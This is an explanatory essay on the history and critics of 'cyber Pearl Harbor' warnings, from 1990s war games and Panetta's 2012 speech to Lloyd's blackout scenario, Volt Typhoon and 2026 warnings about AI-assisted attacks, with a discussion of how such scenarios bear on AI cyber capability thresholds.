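# "Cyber Pearl Harbor" warnings, their critics, and the cyber risk thresholds for advanced AI

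## Where the "cyber Pearl Harbor" warning came from

A "cyber Pearl Harbor" is a hypothetical surprise attack through computer networks that would shock and injure the United States as Japan's bombing of the Pacific Fleet did on 7 December 1941. American officials, consultants and journalists have used the phrase since the 1990s. They usually mean an attack on critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would endanger life or the economy, such as power, water, hospitals, transport and banking. Sean Lawson, who studies how Americans talk about cyber threats, uses the broader term "cyber-doom scenario" in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* for an imagined cyberattack on such systems with catastrophic physical, social or economic effects.

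Critics have disputed the phrase for almost as long as it has been in use. In an early rebuttal, *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (1998), published in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, George Smith called the government's evidence of American vulnerability shaky. The debate now has a practical use, because AI developers have to decide how much hacking ability in a model is too much.

### How a cyberattack works

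Most software has mistakes in it. A vulnerability is a mistake that lets an outsider make a computer do something its owner did not intend, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Security specialists call a vulnerability a zero-day if the software's maker does not yet know about it, since the maker has had no days to fix it. Attackers can often get in without a software flaw, by using a stolen password or getting an employee to open a malicious attachment.

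Either way, the attacker gains access, typically to one machine and with limited rights. The attacker then extends that access by collecting more passwords, gaining administrator rights, moving to other machines and leaving a hidden way back in. Finally, the attacker may copy files, delete them or shut something down. Some attackers wait instead, and gaining access in peacetime in order to disrupt a system later is called pre-positioning.

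A February 1998 intrusion, which the Pentagon named Solar Sunrise, shows that intruders can gain extensive access to computers but have little effect. Richard Clarke, then the White House coordinator for security and infrastructure protection, described it in a speech that December, recorded in USIS Washington File's *Excerpts* (1998). While the United States was preparing to send forces to the Persian Gulf, intruders gained administrator's rights on more than 20 military logistics computers, took thousands of passwords and left trap doors. Clarke said they could have crashed the machines. Officials assumed for days that Iraq was responsible, but the intruders were Californian teenagers.

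The damage an attacker can do at the last stage depends heavily on the kind of computer. Office computers hold data, and a program that erases one will usually erase thousands, because they run the same operating system. The loss can be very expensive, but the owner can restore the files from backups or buy new machines. An industrial control system runs physical equipment such as generators, pumps and valves. Sensors report a pressure or a speed, a controller compares the reading with a target and adjusts the machine, and operators watch the result. An intruder with access to one may be able to switch equipment off. Breaking the equipment is harder, because the attacker has to know what each device does, which commands would push it past its limits, how to get round the safety mechanisms and how to keep the operators from noticing. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that damaged Iranian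 centrifuges, altered the controllers' commands while sending back false readings, as Straub (2021) recounts in *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor*. It had little effect on computers without those particular controllers.

The two kinds of attack overlap somewhat. A company that loses its office computers may stop its plant as a precaution, or because it can no longer bill customers. Still, much of the argument about cyber catastrophe depends on whether a speaker means erased data or broken machinery, and speakers often switch between the two.

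### From a 1991 hearing to the war games

The security consultant Winn Schwartau used the words "electronic Pearl Harbor" in testimony to Congress in 1991, according to Conway's *Media, Fear and the Hyperreal* (2008). He was speaking at a hearing of a House subcommittee on technology on 27 June, which the House published as *Computer security* (1991). Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf* repeats a competing account, which traces the earliest public use to a June 1996 newspaper report about a warning from John Deutch, the director of the CIA. Straub lists several other claimants. The 1991 date looks right for the coinage, and senior officials seem to have taken up the phrase in 1996.

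They had reasons to be receptive. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and Conway describes a worry in Washington that enemies who could not beat American forces on the battlefield would look for another way to hurt the country. Computers were an obvious target, since the armed forces and the economy increasingly depended on them. But officials had almost no real attacks to study, so they held exercises based on imaginary ones.

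RAND, the think tank that had worked on American nuclear strategy, ran an exercise called "The Day After... in Cyberspace" six times between January and June 1995. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes how senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications and computer industries had to handle a crisis around the year 2000, in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia and the United States comes to its defence. According to a contemporary report in The Christian Science Monitor, *US Worries About Growing Threat Of 'Cyberwar' in Information Age*, hidden programs in the scenario knock out telephones and power, bank systems malfunction, and planes and trains crash while American leaders try to work out who is responsible.

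The method came from nuclear planning. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, had presented teams with scenarios in which someone had used a nuclear weapon, then asked them what the government should do. This works well for a bomb because physicists can calculate its effects, but nobody could calculate what a malicious program would do to the power grid. Molander and colleagues acknowledged that the weaknesses of grids and pipelines were poorly understood, and they wanted the government to begin with a risk assessment. The exercise therefore helped show how officials would cope with a successful attack, but it had to assume that such an attack could succeed.

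Several points that the RAND team drew from the exercise have stayed in the debate ever since. The team argued that an attack may require neither much money nor a state's backing, that distance does not protect the American homeland because there is no front line, and that defenders may be unable to tell an attack from an accident or the work of a bored hacker. The team looked for agreement among the participants on how grave the danger was and did not find it. However, a companion brief, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), reports that participants took the threat far more seriously the more they learned about it and debated it. They may have become better informed, or they may have been swayed by hours spent on a frightening scenario, and the exercise could not show which. (Lawson later argued more generally against basing policy on scenarios of this kind.) Molander and colleagues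 also allowed that constant petty attacks might toughen networks, much as infections train an immune system.

Eligible Receiver 97, in June 1997, went a step further because some of the hacking was real. Martelle (2018), writing for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, reconstructed the exercise from declassified files in *Eligible Receiver 97*. A team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces who wanted to make Washington change its policies. The team first targeted power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight American cities, then the military's own telephone, fax and computer networks, beginning with Pacific Command. The exercise also had a physical part that wasn't public until 2018. Participants playing North Korean commandos hijacked a ship at sea, and in the script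 attackers struck two satellite tracking sites, in Guam and Hawaii, and took hostages.

The NSA team used ordinary equipment and tools from the internet. One of its planners said afterwards that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had used only about 30 per cent of what it could have. The team did penetrate the Defense Department's networks, so the exercise is strong evidence that they were vulnerable in 1997. It is weaker evidence that hackers could cause blackouts, because the files that Martelle describes list the "electronic attacks" on power systems among the exercise's fictional events. The exercise still had a large effect on policy. In December 1998 the Pentagon set up its first joint command for defending its networks, a forerunner of today's Cyber Command.

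Clarke gave his speech that same month, on the anniversary of Pearl Harbor, and used the phrase more carefully than many who came after him. He said it was useful for getting people's attention but explained how it misleads. In 1941 Washington knew its enemy and could count Japan's battleships, whereas satellites can't photograph a hacker's arsenal. An electronic attack would also be nationwide, while the bombing hit one place. The Japanese aimed at the fleet and left American industry untouched, but the new attacker would target industry and civilian infrastructure. Clarke concluded that such an attack would be "much, much worse than Pearl Harbor". He also admitted that being unable to count the enemy's forces bothered him because, without pictures of them growing, it was harder to get money from Congress.

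Over these years the imagined attackers changed, while the imagined targets stayed nearly the same. Both exercises had cast hostile states as the attackers, but Lawson notes that much expert writing of the 1990s was about terrorists. Attention moved to states early in the Bush administration, back to terrorists after 11 September 2001, and then to Saddam Hussein's Iraq in the run-up to the 2003 war. Lawson and Middleton, in *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019), find the same pattern over 25 years of the phrase's use. It consistently meant catastrophic physical damage, but people who used it were often vague about who would cause that damage. Lawson and Middleton hold officials mainly responsible and say the press passed the claims along uncritically. Conway puts more of the blame on the media. She counted 105 uses of the phrase and its variants in major world newspapers between 1994 and 2004 and called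 the frequency startling, though it comes to only about ten a year.

### Panetta's speech of 11 October 2012

The best-known version of the warning came from Leon Panetta, a former CIA director who was then Secretary of Defense. The fullest statement is in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012), the official transcript of his speech to business executives aboard the Intrepid, a retired aircraft carrier in New York. He had already given the warning before then. *Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?* (Trautman, 2016) quotes him telling senators at his confirmation hearing that the next Pearl Harbor could well be a cyberattack on the power grid and the financial system, and *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense* (Garamone, 2012) reports that he had used the phrase many times.

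Panetta began with recent attacks. In the weeks before his speech, distributed denial-of-service attacks had hit large American banks. These attacks flood a website with traffic from many machines until customers cannot get through, but they do not break into the bank's systems. Two months before the speech, a virus called Shamoon had struck Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. It replaced system files with an image of a burning American flag, overwrote the rest of the data, and made more than 30,000 computers useless. A similar attack on RasGas, an energy company in Qatar, followed within days. Panetta called Shamoon probably the most destructive attack on the private sector up to then. But it hit office computers, and he reported no damage to wells, pumps or refineries.

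Panetta then said that foreign intruders were probing the computer control systems that run American chemical, electricity and water plants and guide transport, and that in specific cases they had got in. He said they were also trying to build tools that could cause destruction and loss of life. An attacker, he warned, might derail passenger trains or trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate the water supply of major cities, or shut down the grid across large parts of the country. The RAND game 17 years earlier had also included the train and power scenarios.

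In his speech, Panetta cited real cases of blocked websites, erased data and access to control systems. For physical destruction, the most dangerous stage of an attack, he offered only the attackers' intentions. Stuxnet would have been the obvious example, but it was his own government's secret operation and he did not mention it. He may well have known of other evidence that he could not share.

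Panetta then said that the most destructive scenarios involved several cyberattacks at once "in combination with a physical attack on our country", perhaps with attempts to disable military systems and communications as well. He said the collective result could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Two months later, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* (2012) shortened this to cyberattacks on infrastructure such as water or power, leaving out the physical attack. Others have since quoted him in the same way. Panetta was partly responsible, because earlier in the speech he had said that a cyberattack could be as destructive as 9/11, without mentioning bombs or troops.

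He said the attacker could be an aggressor nation or an extremist group. He named Russia, China and Iran as countries that had or were seeking serious cyber abilities, but he named no extremist group that had them. His remarks on deterrence also fit states better. He argued that attackers would hold back if they knew the United States could trace an attack and hold them accountable, but that would deter only an attacker with something to lose.

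Near the end of the speech, Panetta told the audience, "This is a pre-9/11 moment." Before September 2001, he said, the country had failed to organise itself despite warning signs, and had suffered for it. He wanted a law because private companies own most of the infrastructure in question, and the Pentagon could not simply order them to secure it. The Cybersecurity Act of 2012, a bill from Senators Lieberman, Collins, Rockefeller and Feinstein, had failed in August to get the 60 votes it needed to move forward in the Senate. Panetta asked Congress to act on such a bill, to agree baseline standards for power plants, water treatment and gas pipelines, and to protect companies from lawsuits when they shared information about threats. These requests were modest compared with his warnings of derailed trains. They would have been worth considering even if no attack worse than Shamoon ever came,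 since by Panetta's account too few companies had invested in even basic security.

Panetta told Stone in *How Leon Panetta's 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' warning shaped Cyber Command* that he had wanted to wake up the public and show the young Cyber Command that the department stood behind it. He called the phrase a kind of "shock therapy". John Robb, a former Air Force pilot who writes about warfare, told The Christian Science Monitor that it was just a way to get money for budgets. Both can be right about the motive, but that doesn't settle whether the danger was real. Stewart Baker, a former senior NSA official, said in the same article that the concern is genuine if you judge adversaries by their capabilities and not their intentions.

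### What Pearl Harbor and 9/11 each imply

Panetta's scenario combines elements of Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pearl Harbor was a surprise attack by a state on military targets. It killed 2,402 people, damaged or sank 18 ships and brought the United States into the Second World War. In the 2001 attacks, a small group used hijacked airliners to attack mainly civilians in peacetime.

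| | Pearl Harbor | 9/11 | Panetta's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A state with a navy and an air force | A small group, al-Qaida | A nation or an extremist group |
| Target | The Pacific Fleet and its bases | Office towers and the Pentagon | Trains, water, power and military systems |
| Means | Carrier aircraft | Hijacked airliners | Several cyberattacks plus a physical attack |
| Setting | The opening of a war | Peacetime | Left open |

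"Pearl Harbor" implies an enemy with armed forces and war aims, a crisis already under way, and commanders who missed the signs. It also suggests that the military should handle the threat. "9/11" suggests cheap means, civilian victims and attackers whom the threat of retaliation may not stop, and it blames agencies that failed to organise. The terrorist comparison predates 2001. A statement in the record of a 1998 Senate hearing, *S. Hrg. 105-614*, warned against waiting for "an electronic Pearl Harbor or Oklahoma City", the second being the 1995 bombing of a federal building by an American extremist.

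*Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security* (Betz and Stevens, 2013) describes an analogy as a device for transferring meaning from one subject to another, and counts Pearl Harbor and 9/11 among the comparisons people use to add urgency. Using both at once can combine their meanings, so that listeners imagine an attacker with the skills of a state and the recklessness of a terrorist cell. Such an attacker might exist, but evidence that China has the skills and that al-Qaida had the will is not evidence that any one attacker has both.

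Straub proposes splitting the Pearl Harbor analogy into the attacker's goal, the event and its impact, and examining each separately. Drawing on the political scientist John Mueller, Straub notes that Japan hoped to break the American will to fight but strengthened it instead. Mueller calls the military damage an inconvenience, since most of the equipment was close to obsolete or soon repaired. James Lewis, a security analyst in Washington, told The Christian Science Monitor that a foreign state that took down the American grid might repeat Japan's mistake. The analogy therefore includes a reason for states to hold back, which the warnings tend to leave out.

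Lewis thought half of the analogy worked. He found it hard to think of a cyberattack that would kill a lot of people, but easy to imagine a surprise for which the country was unprepared, especially during a tense stand-off with China. The political scientist James Wirtz, whom Straub quotes, describes a similar scenario in which a weaker military power combines a cyberattack with conventional operations, temporarily cripples expensive American forces and presents Washington with a fait accompli. This is probably the closest match to 1941, though it is quite far from poisoned reservoirs. John Arquilla, a professor of defence analysis, rejected the metaphor because cyberspace has no "Battleship Row", no single place where one blow could do so much. But he too thought disruptive attacks could virtually cripple American forces in the field.

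### Why the old dispute matters for AI

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards, such as tighter limits on who may use a model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ties its thresholds to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anyone who sets such a threshold for cyber needs a catastrophe model, which describes who attacks, by what route, how much harm follows and how fast. Panetta could leave most of these details open in a speech, but a company that has to test an AI model must specify them because they determine what it should test for.

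If the attacker is an extremist group with few skills, the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much the AI system adds to what the group could do without it. This includes whether the system can take a novice all the way from a vulnerability to a wrecked pump. A state preparing for war already employs people who can do some of this, so the concern is whether AI would let them attack fifty plants at once instead of two. If the most likely disaster is an attack like Shamoon that spreads to thousands of companies, knowledge of pumps hardly matters. The danger in that case is correlated failure, in which many organisations fail together because they depend on the same software or supplier. A test that only measures whether a model can damage industrial equipment would miss this danger.

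## The case that a catastrophic cyberattack is a real danger

After leaving government, Richard Clarke made the warners' case in *Cyber War* (2010), written with Robert Knake, a security researcher. The book imagines an attack that blacks out more than 150 American cities, sets refineries on fire, crashes trains and kills several thousand people in about fifteen minutes. That year Mike McConnell, a former director of national intelligence, wrote in The Washington Post that the United States was fighting a cyberwar and losing it. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel of lawmakers, officials and outside experts created by Congress, opened its report with a short story about Washington after a cyber disaster. The report recommended, among other things, that the government plan how to restart the economy after a successful attack.

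These authors and Panetta make the same argument, which has four premises. Software can destroy physical equipment. The systems that keep a country running depend on one another and are poorly defended. Hostile states have already broken into some of them. Those states could cause a catastrophe but have chosen not to. The evidence is strongest for the premise that software can destroy equipment and weakest for the premise that states are holding back by choice, which matters most to the argument.

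### Breaking a generator with software

A generator connected to the grid has to turn in step with it. When a circuit breaker disconnects it, the generator loses its load and drifts out of step. If the breaker then closes at the wrong moment, the grid wrenches the rotor back into line, and the jolt strains the shaft and bearings. In 2007 engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory did this to a generator on purpose in the Aurora test.

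*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes two outcomes of generator tests. When the protective relays worked, they disconnected the generator from the grid, which left it intact but delivering no power. When the relays failed, or the testers had compromised them, the generator was badly damaged and could no longer supply the grid.

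The test showed that an attacker can wreck a large machine without touching it, and Stuxnet later did something similar outside a laboratory. The test is much weaker evidence that an attack could cause a national disaster, because the engineers had a generator to themselves and nobody was trying to stop them. Utilities can also fit better protection. Lloyd's assumed that most American companies had done so by 2015 and that about a tenth of generators were still vulnerable.

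### Interdependence and shared software

When the power fails, water pumps stop, traffic lights go out, card payments fail and mobile phone masts run down their batteries within hours. A fault in one place can also cause outages elsewhere. Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) gives the example of an equipment failure at a Maryland plant in April 2015 that cut power to the White House and the Capitol.

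Many of the organisations that run infrastructure have little money for security. Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director, points out in *Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI can hack nearly anything and we aren't ready* (2026) that under-resourced state and local agencies run some of the country's water systems and power distribution. Richer operators also make mistakes. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had a firewall that should have kept out Slammer, a self-spreading program, but a consultant had connected his firm's office to the plant owner's network behind the firewall. Slammer entered through that connection and reached the plant's control network.

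Interdependence also helps defenders, which the warnings tend to omit. When one generator fails, grid operators draw on spare capacity and import power from neighbouring regions. Lloyd's therefore holds that disabling a single machine cannot black out a region.

Shared software is a different kind of dependence, with fewer such cushions. One flaw or bad update can make many systems fail at once, as happened with the NotPetya malware in 2017. In another example, in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, United and Delta airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Marriott and the NSA's classified communications network. On the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026), the host James Lindsay reported that officials blamed neither hostile governments nor criminals. The cause seems to have been a rush to patch flaws that AI systems had found. If engineers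 can cause this by accident, an attacker could presumably do worse on purpose. But Microsoft's email was down for about a day, which is far from a catastrophe.

These two premises are in tension. Code that breaks a generator has to fit that particular equipment, so it doesn't spread easily from plant to plant, while code that spreads everywhere mostly destroys data on office computers. Clarke and Knake's fifteen-minute scenario would require code that spreads widely and also breaks many different kinds of equipment. Lloyd's similarly says that power companies' systems are standardised enough to worry about but varied enough to limit how far any one attack can go.

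### "Business Blackout" step by step

*Business Blackout* is useful because its researchers, at the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, had to quantify a catastrophe. They built the scenario with a panel of 30 experts and meant it as a stress test for insurers, not a prediction.

In the story, an unidentified group hires hackers, who spend months studying the grid and then plant malware in the control rooms of power plants in the north-eastern United States. They get into more than 100 sites, but protective relays would block the attack at 57 per cent of them. More than 70 generators remain vulnerable. The attackers decide that 50 are enough, wait for a hot day in July, and use the Aurora method on all 50 in rapid succession.

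The generators have to fail at nearly the same time, because if they failed one by one over several days, operators would notice and take the rest safely offline. The two grid regions in the scenario use about 194,000 megawatts at their peak, and the researchers estimate that a sudden loss of more than 18,000 megawatts is needed to start a wide outage. The generators therefore also have to be large, since fifty of them would need to average about 360 megawatts each to reach that figure. After a loss that large, undamaged generators disconnect to protect themselves, and the failure cascades across 15 states and Washington, D.C.

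This is where the figure of 93 million people without power comes from. It is simply the whole population of the two regions, as Lloyd's explains in the appendix, and most of them get their power back fairly quickly. About half the area has electricity again within three days, although parts of New York City wait up to two weeks, partly because utilities don't dare reconnect until they know what broke the generators. The researchers worked out three versions:

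| | Standard | Longer | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Time until power is 90% restored | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Average days without power per person | 3.8 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| Assumed shock to confidence | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Direct losses | $61bn | $130bn | $223bn |
| Lost GDP over five years | $243bn | $544bn | $1,024bn |

The researchers estimated direct losses by multiplying the electricity customers would not receive by the loss per kilowatt-hour for each type of customer. They had no sufficiently detailed American figures, so they took the loss values from a survey of 267 business locations in Austria. Those values only cover outages of up to 48 hours, so the researchers applied the 48-hour value to the whole blackout. They called this a worst case because they expected the cost per hour to keep falling.

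The GDP figures also depend on the assumption that, while the power is off, the affected area exports nothing and its consumption and labour productivity fall by half. In the standard version, 29.5 per cent of Americans lose power for an average of 3.78 days in a quarter of about 91 days. Halving their consumption on those days cuts national consumption for the quarter by 0.61 per cent (0.295 × 3.78/91 × 0.5). The same calculation gives 2.24 per cent in the extreme version. The researchers fed these shocks and the assumed blow to confidence into a model of the economy, then added up the shortfall in GDP over five years.

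The trillion-dollar figure, which is the one people remember, is reached only if the attackers destroy or damage twice as many generators, a fifth of all generators are vulnerable instead of a tenth, power takes twice as long to come back, and the shock to confidence is four times as large. Direct losses make up only about 22 per cent of the total. A trillion dollars would be roughly 1 per cent of what the American economy produced over five years, so even this scenario would be a bad recession rather than an economic collapse.

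Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable but places it within the one-in-200-year benchmark that insurers must be able to survive. In the appendix, the researchers fitted curves to 1,102 American outages from 2002 to 2014. By those curves, a loss of electricity as large as in the extreme version would happen once every 50 to 100 years. But storms and other natural causes dominate the list, so the curves don't show how often an attacker would succeed. The data also look faulty. One entry attributes a loss of 330,000 megawatts in one of the two regions to thunderstorms in July 2012, which is well above the peak demand of both regions together. Perhaps somebody entered the number of customers as megawatts.

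Lloyd's expects few injuries in the attack itself but more deaths as the blackout continues, from heat in nursing homes, failed hospital equipment and road accidents. The scenario includes 10,000 people who need treatment after a chemical leaks into the water supply, but it gives no total for deaths. The standard version of the scenario would meet OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage if lost GDP counts, but not if only direct losses do.

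The researchers doubted that criminal gangs or activist hackers would be behind the attack, because gangs would find easier ways to make money and activists lacked the organisation. The attack would take a skilled team, many months and several million dollars. In the story, suspicion falls on a few hostile states, though investigators never prove anything.

### Volt Typhoon

Gaining access to American control rooms is one of the hardest parts of a catastrophic cyberattack, and American agencies believe that China has made some progress toward it. In February 2024, CISA, the country's civilian cyber agency, issued the advisory *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* with the NSA and the FBI. The agencies judged that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning itself on networks so that it could disrupt or destroy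 critical infrastructure in a major crisis or war with the United States.

They based this on their own work at organisations that the group had broken into. In an accompanying statement, which the transport security agency also published (TSA, 2024), the agencies described a shift in Chinese activity from espionage towards pre-positioning and warned of attacks that would endanger Americans' physical safety and slow down the military. The group is hard to find because it "lives off the land", using the legitimate administrative tools already on a computer instead of malware that a scanner might recognise.

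More evidence of Chinese access has appeared since. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reported that in August 2026 American authorities broke up a yearslong campaign that had used hijacked internet-connected devices. Court records named the Energy Department and power companies among the targets. Two months later, researchers described another covert network, built from hijacked devices that the hackers replaced rapidly. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Volt Typhoon had used it to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. The operation had run for three years, according to *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The group evidently kept operating after it was publicly exposed.

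It is hard to read all this as threat inflation, because investigators found the intruders on real machines. The intruders' purpose is an inference, however. The advisory places the group on IT networks, so they would still have to get from office computers to the industrial control systems. Such access can also provide leverage in peacetime, even if nobody is sure that an attack would work. In *The Cyber Gap*, a report from September 2026, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue that China wants this leverage as well as the ability to wreak havoc in a conflict.

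### What a quiet record proves

No cyberattack has yet done anything like what Clarke and Knake imagined. Those who warn of such an attack explain this by incentives. A state that used its access in peacetime would reveal it, lose it when the victims cleaned up their systems, and risk retaliation, for very little gain. In a war, such as one over Taiwan, the same state might gain a lot by delaying American forces or frightening the public. On this view, Volt Typhoon's years of access without destruction are what one would expect from a capable attacker.

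The obvious objection is that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because an attack would confirm it and its proponents could explain the absence of one by saying the enemy is waiting.

But quiet years can count as evidence. They count against a theory to the extent that the theory led us to expect an attack in those years. Suppose you think it equally likely that a certain group can or cannot cause a catastrophe. If the group is a terrorist organisation that would almost certainly have used the ability, with a probability of 90 per cent, then a quiet record should cut your belief that it has the ability from 50 per cent to about 9. If it is a government that had only a 10 per cent chance of using the ability in peacetime, your belief should hardly move, from 50 per cent to about 47. (These numbers are only illustrations, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact values.)

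The record is therefore strong evidence against Panetta's warning about an extremist group, at least up to now. Such groups have had the motive for decades and little fear of retaliation, so they have probably not caused a cyber catastrophe because they couldn't or because bombs were easier. The record is much weaker evidence about China, which has not fought the United States since computers began to run power grids.

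Ferren and colleagues argue that the United States lacks a credible deterrent against Chinese hacking. If they are right, fear of American retaliation can't explain much of China's restraint. People who warn of a catastrophic attack can't easily complain that deterrence is missing and also credit it for the absence of such an attack. A better explanation for them would be that China is saving its access for a war. Or the threat of retaliation may be too weak to stop intrusions but strong enough to stop an attack that kills people. That seems plausible, since governments tolerate far more spying than sabotage.

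A war can test the claim that attackers are saving their access for wartime. The longest test so far is Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, which began in 2022. Russian missiles and drones have done far more damage to Ukraine's power grid than Russian hackers have, which is evidence against the warnings. The best reply is that Russia had little need to hack power stations it could hit with missiles. China could not bomb a power station in Ohio without risking nuclear war, so hacking might look like a safer way to hurt the American homeland, though the US government might not consider a cyberattack any less serious than a bombing.

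### The warnings of 2026

The latest warnings depend less on restraint and come from people who believe AI has changed what attackers can do, so that we can no longer infer much from the old record. Early in the year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, privately told officials that its upcoming Mythos model made large-scale attacks much more likely in 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

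On 27 August more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. As CBS News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026), the signatories said there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences before AI-assisted attacks threatened institutions such as hospitals. The AI developers' warning deserves attention because they know better than anyone what their unreleased models can do. Many of the other signatories sell security products, but Citi, Visa and Zurich Insurance also signed, and companies like these would bear the losses.

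Attar and Habib (2026) give the clearest account of the window for defenders to fix security flaws in *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, written for the hedge fund Bridgewater. A few companies own the best AI models and give trusted partners early access to find and fix flaws. The window lasts until attackers can download models that are nearly as good. Attar and Habib think it has already begun to close, because developers released the first open models with serious hacking ability in the summer of 2026.

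Bridgewater invests on the assumption that there is a one-in-three chance that a cyberattack will destabilise the economy within a year. To support this estimate, the firm built a history of cyber incidents from public disclosures, press reports and company filings, and adjusted it for delays in reporting. Attar and Habib found steep growth in incidents and in the share that people attribute to AI. Attackers' use of zero-days had roughly doubled since those open models came out, and the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from a month to 11 days.

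These are good reasons to expect more attacks, but it is much harder to justify a one-in-three chance of a destabilising one. That chance depends on how severe the worst incidents are, which can't be determined by counting incidents. Attar and Habib leave the potential impacts to a later piece. Some of the growth may also come from defenders using AI to detect more incidents. Still, Bridgewater stands to lose money if it is badly wrong, unlike most forecasters. An investor may also reasonably prepare for a disaster that is somewhat less likely than the figure suggests.

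The two Axios reports from the autumn rest on interviews. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told her they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI replied that it runs such exercises but does not treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. RAND's players in 1995 had also rehearsed a disaster that had never happened, but according to Curi, many of today's planners believe the one they are rehearsing will happen.

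For *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, business, AI and security, including AI enthusiasts and people who want to shut AI down. All of them expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. Their agreement is some evidence because they agree on little else, but they may well have been reading the same reports and talking to each other. The article also quotes Bridgewater's estimate, so the two are not entirely independent evidence.

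The leaders' shared view was also fairly modest. They compared cyber trouble in 2027 to the weather, something people would have to live with. Most top officials and AI leaders expected at least small strikes and feared much larger ones. In their best case, people would lose access to their bank or to air travel for a day, mostly because of botched repairs. VandeHei and Allen could therefore be right about frequent outages even if no attacker ever caused a serious one.

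Bridgewater's estimate, a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilising" attack in the year to November 2027, is much bolder. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe had stayed the same since Schwartau's testimony in 1991, 35 years without one would rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level, any chance above about 8 per cent a year. Bridgewater's figure is about four times that. An "economically destabilising" attack may be a lower bar than the catastrophes people warned of in the 1990s, but the estimate still makes sense only if the danger has risen sharply, as Attar and Habib argue it has. A single year will not settle whether they are right, because even if their odds are exactly right, there is a two-in-three chance that no such attack happens by November 2027.

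## The case that cyberwar is overstated

Sceptics point out that there has been no catastrophe so far, and they also make three arguments about cyberattacks themselves. The conceptual argument is that a cyberattack is not an act of war. The strategic argument is that anyone able to cause a catastrophe would usually gain too little from it. The operational argument is that such an attack is much harder to carry out than the warnings suggest. People on both sides tend to conflate these arguments, although it is possible to accept one and reject the other two.

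### Whether a cyberattack can be an act of war

Political scientist Thomas Rid set out the conceptual argument in a 2012 article, "Cyber War Will Not Take Place". He drew three conditions from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who defined war as an act of force to make an enemy do one's will. An act of war must be violent, meaning at least potentially lethal. It must be instrumental, a means of forcing something on the enemy. It must also be political, and Rid adds that one side must eventually claim the act or be blamed for it. No cyberattack he knew of met all the conditions, so he put the known cases into three older categories: sabotage, which weakens or destroys an economic or military system; espionage, which steals secrets; and subversion, which undermines trust in an authority.

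John Stone's *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2013) disputes the condition about lethality. Stone, who teaches strategy at King's College London, thinks Rid treats force, violence and lethality as if they always came together. His counterexample is the American bombing of Schweinfurt, a Bavarian centre of ball-bearing production. Two raids in 1943 killed 203 and 276 people on the ground, but the deaths were incidental to the Allies' aim of destroying the factories. If breaking things is only sabotage, Stone argues, we would have to call these raids sabotage too, along with much of the way Western countries have fought since. He also sees no reason why a state could not wage war without anyone ever learning who was responsible.

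As Stone quotes him, Rid requires an act of war to be "potentially or actually lethal" for somebody on at least one side. Killing does not have to be the purpose, so bombing a town like Schweinfurt qualifies. To refute Rid, Stone would instead need an act of war that put nobody's life at risk.

Stone responds more convincingly to another objection, that typing hardly seems like an act of force. A stiletto slid gently between the ribs also takes little force, because its thin blade turns a small push into a deep wound. Stone calls technology a "violence multiplier" and thinks a few keystrokes can likewise start something very violent. Rid answered in *More Attacks Less Violence* (2013) that violence through code is always indirect. Code on its own can affect only a computer-controlled machine, not a human body, so an attacker who wants to kill people must first turn some machine into a weapon.

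Rid's answer helps us judge the danger, because it means that a would-be killer has to find a suitable machine and learn how to misuse it. We can't judge the danger from his definition of war. If extortionists blacked out a city for money and thousands of people died, it would not be war by his definition, because the extortionists had no political aim. But a border skirmish that killed one soldier could meet all his conditions.

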